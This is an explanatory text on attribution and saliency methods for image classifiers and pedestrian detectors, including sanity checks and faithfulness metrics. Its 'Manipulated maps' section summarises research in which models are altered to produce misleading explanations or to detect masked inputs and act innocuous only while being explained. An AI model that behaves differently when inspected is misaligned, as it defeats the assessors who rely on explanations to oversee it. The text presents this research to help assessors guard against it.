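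When several features are useful for a task, networks tend to learn the simple ones, such as background textures or watermarks, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A model can also learn a shortcut because it usually gives the right answer. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that neighbouring objects in satellite images usually belong to the same class. A model that classifies a building by its surroundings will therefore do well on average but fail on exceptions, such as one collapsed house in an intact street.

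### Tracing a score back to the image

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's score and divides it among the units that produced it. If two units contributed 6 and 4 to a horse score of 10, they receive those amounts. If three-quarters of the first unit's input came from the tag, the tag receives 4.5 of that unit's 6. The program repeats this layer by layer until it has divided the whole score among the pixels.

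Grad-CAM, another widely used method, works on an intermediate layer of the network. The outputs of that layer form a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern, such as legs or stripes, at each position in the image. To explain a pedestrian score, the program takes four steps:

1. It calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a value in a feature map rose slightly.
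2. It averages the gradients over each feature map to obtain a weight for that map.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results at each position and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and displays it in colour.

Suppose the feature map for legs has a weight of 0.5 and the one for stripes has a weight of 1.0. At the pedestrian's position, the maps have values of 0.8 and 0.1, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.5. On the crossing, the values are 0.1 and 0.9, and the sum is 0.95. The finished map therefore highlights the crossing almost twice as strongly as the pedestrian.

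Railway companies already use attribution methods on production models. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions systems that recognise wayside signals and systems that classify defects in wheel treads.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass through the model, but it suits detectors less well than classifiers. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on the detector YOLOv3, Grad-CAM highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of explaining a single detection.

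A map also cannot highlight something absent from the image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images and then misclassified a sheep in an image without the patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the real cause. The shuttle's team would have the same difficulty if it made maps only for missed pedestrians, because they may be the ones away from crossings. The team also needs maps for the pedestrians the detector found.

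### Covering parts of the image

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. They cover parts of the image and observe how the output changes. *RISE* (2018) defined the importance of a pixel as the average score over all random masks that leave that pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues extended the idea to detectors in a method called D-RISE:

1. Generate 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell has a 50% chance of being visible. The program enlarges the grid and shifts it by a random amount, so that the cell borders fall in different places.
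2. Choose the detection to explain, for example the box around one pedestrian.
3. Run the detector on all 5,000 masked images.
4. In each masked image, find the proposed box most similar to the chosen one and record the similarity.
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

Regions that the detector needs are visible in most of the high-similarity masks, so they appear bright. The similarity is the product of three numbers: the overlap of the two boxes (IoU), the agreement between their class probabilities, and the detector's estimate that the box contains an object. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 give a similarity of about 0.50. Because the numbers are multiplied, a box in the wrong place or with the wrong class has a low similarity.

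The repeated runs make D-RISE slow. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Maps for 10,000 test images would take 8 to 20 days on one of these processors, so a team would normally analyse a sample.

Step 2 also works for an object the detector missed, because the team can enter the annotator's box instead. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a missed backpack, and the map highlighted its straps. This suggests that the model had picked up useful features and lost the object at a later stage, perhaps when the software discarded duplicate boxes. A map that highlighted nothing relevant would have meant that the model had probably never learned the features. For the shuttle, the team would fix the first fault in the software that runs after the model and the second by adding training images.

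Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether the maps reveal spurious features by adding one to the training images. They put a coloured dot on a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on the images. On clean test images, average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. A dot placed on empty background could make the detector report a hydrant, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. The average map for all hydrants also had a bright spot in the corner. The experiment shows that the maps can reveal a strong, compact feature, but the researchers already knew which feature to look for.

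*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) later adapted D-RISE to the newer detector YOLOv8 and proposed a variant that generates the masks differently.

### Turning maps into a measurement

A few striking pictures are weak evidence, because the person who selected them may have passed over a thousand ordinary ones. A team can instead calculate the same number for every map:

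share inside the box = positive attribution inside the box / positive attribution in the whole image

If the positive values add up to 50 and those inside the pedestrian's box add up to 30, the box's share is 60%. The team can average this share over thousands of images and compare the averages across slices of the data.

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the measure detects reliance on the background. The researchers generated six sets of synthetic images of 82 types of German traffic sign. Three sets showed each sign in its typical surroundings, such as countryside behind a wildlife warning, and the other three used random backgrounds. The researchers trained three classifiers on each set, then calculated the share of attribution inside the sign for 16,400 test images with typical backgrounds.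 They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a masking method that credits each image region with its average effect on the score.

The table compares classifiers trained on random backgrounds with those trained on typical backgrounds, using signs seen from the front. Accuracy is measured on test images with random backgrounds.

| Classifier | Share inside the sign, Kernel SHAP (random → typical) | Share inside the sign, Grad-CAM (random → typical) | Accuracy (random → typical) |
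|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% → 63.3% | 54.7% → 58.7% | 99.83% → 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% → 61.9% | 81.5% → 68.7% | 99.80% → 99.75% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% → 73.1% | 91.9% → 90.4% | 99.77% → 99.74% |

After training on typical backgrounds, the share of attribution inside the sign was lower in five of the six comparisons, as one would expect if the classifiers had learned to use the background. Accuracy hardly changed. For ConvNeXt-Small, errors rose from 17 to 20 per 10,000 images, which few teams would notice. The one exception also involved ConvNeXt-Small, for which Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP gave opposite results.

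A low share can have a legitimate cause. ConvNeXt-Small had a share of 58% for triangular signs when it was trained on all the shapes together, but 66% when it was trained only on triangular signs. A likely reason is that a classifier has to look at the edge of a sign and beyond it to recognise the shape, which is unnecessary if all the signs are triangles. This legitimate use of the background changed the share more than the typical backgrounds did under Kernel SHAP. Classifiers trained on typical backgrounds were also slightly more accurate on typical test images, so the background helped when it was typical.

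A fixed limit on the share of attribution inside a pedestrian's bounding box, such as "at least 60%", would be hard to justify, partly because the share depends on the pedestrian's size. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, a box that covers 2% of the image receives 2% of the attribution. Sielemann and colleagues calculated Kernel SHAP for squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may be narrower than one square, which would then also cover some background. The share is more useful for comparing slices of the test data with pedestrians of similar size, using the same model and method. If it is much lower in one slice, the team should find out why.

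### Finding recurring strategies

Averages can hide a strategy that the model uses only occasionally. If one in five horse maps highlights a tag, the average map will still show mostly horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which measures how similar the maps for one class are to one another and groups similar maps using a standard clustering method. A person then examines a few images from each group instead of thousands of separate maps.

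For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

The method also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The software had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this padding, and its output changed strongly when the researchers changed the padding. They had not noticed the fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, but the clustering separated the padded aeroplane images from the rest.

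Petsiuk and colleagues clustered D-RISE maps on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found no such anomalies. Before clustering, they cropped each map around the detected object and scaled it to a common size. The shuttle's team would have to do the same, because pedestrians appear all over the image and the maps would otherwise be grouped by position. A group with a bright area below the feet would then suggest that the detector relies on something on the ground.

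*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) automates more of the search. It groups images by where a spurious feature contributes to the output, then tests whether changing those regions inside the trained model alters the model's performance. The paper notes that some other methods combine evidence from the whole dataset, which assumes that the spurious feature is always in the same place.

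### Looking for concepts inside the network

A bright area under a pedestrian's feet could mean the model is responding to stripes, shoes or a shadow. Concept methods try to identify which of these the model has recognised. In one common type of test, people collect pictures of a concept, such as zebra crossings, and a program looks for a direction in the network's internal values that separates these pictures from others. If the pedestrian score rises when the values move in that direction, the model is sensitive to crossings.

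In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) start instead from the network. They treat each feature map as a possible concept and use LRP to calculate how much it contributed to a detection. To find out what the feature map represents, a person looks at the images in which it contributed most. The program then maps the attribution for that concept alone and calculates the share of it outside the object's box.

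An explainability analysis of the detector YOLOv6 showed that concepts related to dogs contributed to the detection of frisbees. Removing the dog from a picture with image-editing software made the detector miss the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts inside the network lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and hardly changed it in pictures without one.

The same detector used concepts such as splashing water and the beach to detect people, but this dependence seems weaker. In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also showed a person, but only 5% of images with a person showed a surfboard. Switching off the person concepts affected surfboard detections much more than the reverse. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the great variety of settings in which people appear in COCO. A detector trained only on the roads of one hospital site would see far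 less variety, so it might depend more on the surroundings to detect people.

To check the measure, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and recorded how much each concept's contribution changed. The correlation between this change and the share outside the box was between 0.55 and 0.80 for the four models. The measure is therefore a reasonable guide to which concepts depend on the background, but it can be wrong about any one of them.

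### Editing the image

A counterfactual image differs from the original in one respect, such as a missing dog. If the detector's output changes and the edit introduced nothing else, that difference caused the change. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) automated this test in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. Their program deletes one labelled object from an image, fills the gap with plausible background, and runs the model again.

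One explainability analysis examined a model that labels every pixel as road, sidewalk or another class. The model's intersection over union (IoU) for sidewalk was 0.67 on 258 images with cars but only 0.40 on 149 images without cars. This comparison alone does not prove that the model relied on cars, because streets without cars may differ in other ways. Edited images are better evidence. In one of them, deleting a car made the model label part of the road as sidewalk.

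Shetty and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO. If an image shows a keyboard and a monitor, removing the monitor should leave a higher keyboard score than removing the keyboard. In 34% of cases, the classifier gave the image without the object a higher score for that object than at least one image that still contained it. The researchers then added edited images to the training data and penalised the model for such errors, which reduced the share to 25%. Mean average precision, the standard score, stayed at 0.60 and so did not reflect the improvement.

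The edit itself can affect the result if it leaves blurred or unnatural areas. Shetty and colleagues deleted only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because their program filled larger gaps poorly.

### From a suspicious map to a new requirement

In an example with invented figures, the shuttle's team could use these methods together as follows. The team makes D-RISE maps for 3,000 detected pedestrians, which takes about 58 hours. On average, 71% of the attribution lies inside the bounding box for people away from crossings, but only 44% does for people of similar size on crossings. Clustering the maps produces one large group in which the brightest area is below the feet, and nearly all the images in that group show a zebra crossing.

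The team now hypothesizes that the detector needs the stripes to find some of these pedestrians. It may instead use the stripes as an extra cue but still find the people without them. The maps cannot show which is true, so the team takes 1,000 test images from separate encounters, each with one pedestrian on a crossing, and paints over the stripes with plain asphalt. As a control, it repaints an equally large area of road elsewhere in a second copy of each image, leaving the crossing intact.

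| Version of the image | Pedestrians found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 990 of 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Another part of the road repainted | 986 of 1,000 | 98.6% |
| Crossing removed | 871 of 1,000 | 87.1% |

Repainting alone lowers the detection rate by 0.4 percentage points, while removing the crossing lowers it by 11.9. The detector therefore depends on the crossing to find more than a tenth of these pedestrians. Because edited images may still differ from real ones, the team also records 500 new encounters with people away from crossings. The detector finds 440 of them, or 88%.

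The team adds a requirement that the component detect at least 98% of pedestrians who are more than three metres from any crossing. It also requires both the training and the test images to include enough of these pedestrians. After retraining the model, the team tests it on encounters that were not used in this investigation.

The maps suggested that the detector might depend on the crossings, and the tests showed that it did. If recall had stayed at 98.6% without the crossings, the maps would have given no reason to reject the detector. Even if the maps had shown nothing unusual, the team would still have had to test the detector on pedestrians away from crossings, because the ODD includes the whole site.

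### Explaining errors by the conditions

The methods so far explain the model's outputs by parts of the image or of the network. A team can also explain the model's errors by properties of the scene, such as distance or weather. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, did this for pedestrians in the nuScenes driving dataset. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from such properties whether a detector would miss a given pedestrian. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each property contributed to the forest's predictions.

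A property's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that property is added, across every order in which the properties could be added. Suppose the forest predicts a 10% chance of a miss given no information about a pedestrian, 20% given only that the person is far away, 30% given only that the person is partly hidden, and 60% given both. Distance adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20 points. Being partly hidden adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. Kernel SHAP estimates the same quantity for regions of an image.

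Kuznietsov and colleagues analysed three camera-based and three lidar-based detectors. The camera-based ones found 52% to 57% of pedestrians, and their misses depended mainly on distance, apparent size and how much of the person was hidden. For two of the lidar-based detectors, the person's speed and posture also mattered. Lidar-based detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. A team using lidar at a hospital should therefore test its detector on waiting and seated patients as a separate group.

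Weather seemed to have little effect, but the recordings contained hardly any bad weather. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, and the rain was never heavy. This kind of analysis can only identify the effects of conditions that vary in the data. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that the Shapley values describe the random forest and do not necessarily show what causes the detector's errors. For one lidar-based detector, PointPillars, the length of the pedestrian's box ranked first by Shapley value, while simpler statistics pointed to speed and posture.

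### Fitting rules to the errors

Simple rules are easier to read than a random forest. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* fits them to the errors of YOLOv5 on BDD100K. For each of 6,127 images, the researchers recorded the weather, type of road, time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast, along with whether the detector had made an error. A program then formed groups of images with similar conditions, each around a typical example called a prototype. The degree to which an image belongs to a group is

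membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is the difference between the image's conditions and the prototype's, and σ is the spread of the group. An image with exactly the prototype's conditions has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of σ has 0.5. Because membership is gradual, the rules are called fuzzy. Each has the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to be reliable" (or unreliable).

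The program produced ten rules. Eight predicted reliable detection, including one for snowy city streets by day. The other two predicted errors, one on very dark city streets at night in clear weather and one on overcast city streets by day with a certain combination of brightness and contrast. The researchers excluded both sets of conditions from the ODD, which left 87% of the 2,626 images set aside for validation. The written exclusions give each prototype's exact brightness and contrast instead of a range, so someone would still have to decide where the excluded conditions begin.

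They also calculated a crash rate for the remaining conditions. They put the miss rate at 23%, assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, and treated every miss as a crash. At 40 km/h and ten images per second, this gives 0.00051 crashes per image, or about 18 an hour. This figure is much too pessimistic, because a crash in their scenario requires 14 missed images in a row. Still, it cannot support a claim that the remaining conditions are safe.

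Finally, the researchers used the rules as a runtime monitor that rejects images taken in doubtful conditions. The table compares this monitor with others, giving results as percentages of all images tested.

| Monitor | Detector errors caught | Detector errors not caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
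| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The study's abstract claims that the fuzzy rules increased safety more than other monitors did, but the rules caught the fewest errors, far fewer than random choice did. Their advantage is that they seldom rejected a correct output. They rejected 3.2% of the images, and the detector had made an error in 55% of those, compared with about 41% of all images. Errors that could cause a collision with a stopped car occurred in only about 11 images, and the rules caught none of them.

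The rules are therefore a poor safety monitor, but they can suggest conditions to exclude from the ODD, such as dark streets and overcast days. A team can test these conditions on new images before excluding them.

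## How far can the explanations be trusted?

The shuttle's team could trust the maps of the zebra crossings only because tests with edited images and new recordings confirmed them. Without such tests, it is hard to tell a faithful map from one that just looks sensible.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if an attribution map (also called a saliency map) explains a model, it has to change when the model changes. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and made a new map after each step. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them.

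Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Such a map of a pedestrian looks convincing because it traces the pedestrian's outline.

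Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several layers of the model were scrambled, a bird in the picture was still recognisable in the map, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original. The method averages the gradients while the image fades in from a baseline, such as a black image, then multiplies them by the difference between image and baseline. This multiplication explains why the bird remained recognisable. Suppose the baseline is black, a white stripe has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt has a brightness of 0.1. Average gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 in the trained model give attributions of 0.45 and 0.04, while random gradients of −0.6 and 0.7 give −0.54 and 0.07. If the display ignores the sign, the stripe dominates both maps.

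*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the original test depends on the images used. In its experiment, each image contained two objects, and separate models were trained to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to recognise, so it passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be suitable for some uses.

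Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scrambled three detectors trained on COCO and scored by eye how much the saliency maps changed, with higher scores for greater changes.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network lacks the type of unit at which the method discards negative gradients, so the method behaves like a plain gradient. With only 15 images, the ranking of the detectors is uncertain, but the shuttle's team cannot rely on a pass from another network and has to scramble the weights of its own detector. Even then, a pass shows only that the map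 depends on the weights, and the map may still highlight the wrong things.

### Looking for a fault nobody knows about

During a readiness check, the team does not know which spurious features to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation using models trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to training images, always with the same class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

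They then compared maps on a similarity scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag. On the dog pictures, the sound model's maps scored as high as 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. The maps also did not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

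An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault in this case. For three of the four methods, however, the faulty and sound models' maps had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has only one model and cannot know what a sound model's maps would look like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more favourable conclusion that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features.

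The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible spurious features. The table gives the median answers.

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
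|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions rated the faulty model at least as highly as the sound one. Attribution maps lowered the faulty model's rating to the middle of the scale, so people doubted the model but did not reject it. Its median rating fell to 2 only when people saw concept scores combined with a warning.

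Lapuschkin and colleagues could find that the horse classifier relied on a tag because the tag appeared in their images. The shuttle's team should therefore draw its maps from the whole test set, including images of pedestrians on crossings, beside parked ambulances and under street lamps.

### Different methods, different answers

The team could also make maps with several methods and check whether the maps agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

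Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between two explanations by the share of top-ranked features they have in common. If each method names the five most important regions of an image and three regions appear on both lists, the agreement is 60%. For an image classifier, KernelSHAP and LIME, another masking method, agreed on 95% of the top regions. But for two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the correlation between their rankings of individual pixels was 0.001. Part of the contrast comes from comparing regions in one case and pixels in the other, because two maps can both highlight a pedestrian while ranking individual pixels differently.

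Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, work in similar ways, so they may share the same errors. In one study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that used tabular data. In 86% of responses, the practitioners followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

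*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. In a readiness check, disagreement between explanations is a useful warning, and this training would remove it without showing that any of the explanations is faithful. The paper also suggests treating explanations as signals alongside other validation and verification, which is more helpful.

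Some disagreement is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once if the features are strongly correlated. Suppose every crossing on the hospital site has a lowered kerb. One training run may produce a detector that relies on the stripes, and another an equally accurate one that relies on the kerb. A faithful ranking puts the stripes first for one detector and the kerb first for the other, so it is not stable across training runs. A ranking that ties them is stable but incomplete. The team therefore has to repeat its analysis after every retraining, and should test stripes and kerbs together as well as separately.

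### Manipulated maps

A supplier that has to deliver explanations with its model has a reason to make them look good, and *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) shows how it could do so. Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned three well-known image classifiers with an added training term that rewarded misleading explanation maps. The classifiers largely kept their accuracy, but their Grad-CAM and LRP maps changed radically.

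*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) then showed theoretically that someone can alter a model to produce chosen explanation maps without changing any class probability on the data, so a performance test cannot detect the change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a different weakness in masking methods. Images with hidden regions look unnatural, so an attacker can train a model to recognise them and give innocuous outputs only while someone is explaining it.

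An attacker can also manipulate an explanation by changing the image. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) made imperceptible changes to images that drastically altered the map but kept the model's output constant. Smoothing the explanation made this much harder. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulated explanations of CLIP-based models in the same way, so the problem persists in newer networks.

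The shuttle's assessor chooses the test images, so a manipulated model is the greater risk. The assessor can reduce this risk by making the maps independently, with a method the supplier did not know about in advance. These experiments also matter when everyone is honest, because they show that a map can depend on properties of the network that don't affect its outputs for real images, so a strange map does not always mean that the network behaves strangely.

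### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution shows how the output would change if a feature changed. For the shuttle, the question might be whether slightly fainter stripes would lower a pedestrian's score. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- **The method is complete.** The attributions of all features add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
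- **The method is linear.** If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.
- **The baseline lies elsewhere.** At least some baseline values fall outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- **The model type is flexible.** It can represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can.

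SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. If the only feature is the brightness of the stripes, with an actual value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the attribution at the score for 0.5 minus the score for 0, regardless of the scores at other brightnesses.

| Detector | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
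| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

Small changes in the stripes don't affect detector A but strongly affect detector B, yet both have an attribution of 0.5. Detector C is affected as strongly as B but has an attribution of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such detectors always exist, whatever behaviour the user wants to distinguish. For any rule that judges a model only by these attributions,

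specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed probability of flagging a model that depends on the feature, and specificity is its guaranteed probability of clearing one that does not. If the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is at most 10%. The user could do as well without the attributions by flagging 90% of models at random.

The theorem describes the worst case among all models that the network type can represent, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the three image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better. But the image experiments treated single pixels as features, and a single pixel rarely matters to a classifier, so these experiments are weak evidence about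 whole regions such as a crossing. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

The theorem does not cover several cases. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change. Grad-CAM and D-RISE also fall outside the theorem because their values do not add up in the required way, but that does not make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when masking methods such as RISE work.

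The user can also skip the attribution and change the feature directly. Suppose the score can change by at most L times the change in the feature. If the tester tries n random values within a range δ, the probability of detecting an effect of at least ε on the score is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never flags a model that does not react. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials detect the effect with a probability of 92%. With L = 10, reaching 90% takes 57 trials.

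This is a real guarantee, but the number of trials it requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 trials for ten pixels and L = 1. L is also hard to establish for a large detector. The shuttle's team can keep the number of trials manageable by fading the whole crossing as a single feature, but the result then applies only to that kind of change.

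### Scores for faithfulness and their flaws

Researchers have also tried to measure faithfulness directly. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels one step at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. In an insertion test, it adds pixels to an empty image in the same order. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

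Suppose the shuttle's detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9. The program removes the image a quarter at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and the score falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The area under this curve is 0.225. If the program removed the pixels in random order, the score might fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.54. The smaller area means that the map's ranking is much better than chance.

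An image with a quarter of its pixels blacked out is itself an out-of-distribution input, so the score in these tests may fall because of the black patches and not because the detector has lost the evidence it used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes two attempts to solve this problem. ROAR retrains the model on the images with pixels removed, and several attribution methods scored close to random under it. ROAD fills the gaps more naturally. The results still depend on the size of the removed patches, on what replaces them, and on whether the tester records the score for the predicted class or the correct one.

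The tests used to score explanation maps can themselves be unreliable. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests often do poorly at distinguishing the maps of valid methods from random ones. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods, and the tests ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tends to favour broad maps, and therefore advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

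Some newer methods, such as the one in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), optimise the insertion and deletion scores directly, so a high score from them is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along that sequence of images. The network may compute the output differently when given the whole image.

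These scores are still useful for rejecting bad maps, provided the team compares them with scores for random maps. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) made this comparison on 2,000 images for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps scored 0.20 higher than random ones on insertion. A comparison between models, however, can reverse depending on how the scores are calculated. Retraining pruned versions of the network with a technique called distillation increased the gain over random maps, but their insertion scores were lower than the original's when divided by each model's confidence. A report should therefore state the settings and give the raw scores.

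Benchmarks with a known answer avoid the problem of unnatural images. For example, Adebayo and colleagues planted tags, and Petsiuk and colleagues added coloured dots to fire hydrants. But planted features are usually simple and strong, so a method that finds a bright dot may still miss a detector's dependence on the texture of wet asphalt.

### Transformers and detectors

Vision transformers compute attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Maps based on these weights can be poor explanations, even though the weights seem to offer one directly. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measured faithfulness by removing patches from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and taking the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. A larger difference means a more faithful map.

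| Method | ImageNet | Two classes from PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LRP | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, did worst on both. BiCAM is the study's own method, and its lead over AGCAM is small. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 networks and found no earlier method that was reliable on all families of vision transformers. It also found that Faithfulness Correlation, another common measure, was indistinguishable from noise wherever the researchers could calculate it.

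Explanation maps for transformers can also highlight different parts of an image when it is mirrored. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) made the maps much more consistent by training the transformers further, which slightly reduced their accuracy. The shuttle's team could use mirroring as a quick test, because a mirrored pedestrian should produce a mirrored map.

For detectors, one faithfulness score is not enough. *EIVE* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for transformer-based detectors, measures insertion and deletion for both class confidence and box overlap. It tested five detectors on COCO and two of them on street scenes and dark images. Its method did better overall, but a competing method had better deletion scores in some comparisons, so the choice of measure affects which method seems best.

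*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested Grad-CAM maps for deepfake detection on fakes from 20 image generators. Removing the highlighted regions changed the detector's output as the map predicted when the detector could recognise the fakes, but the map was unrelated to the effect when it could not. The correlation between the detector's competence and the faithfulness of its maps was 0.94. If pedestrian detectors behave the same way, maps are least reliable in the slices where the team most needs an explanation, such as children after dark.

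### What people do with the maps

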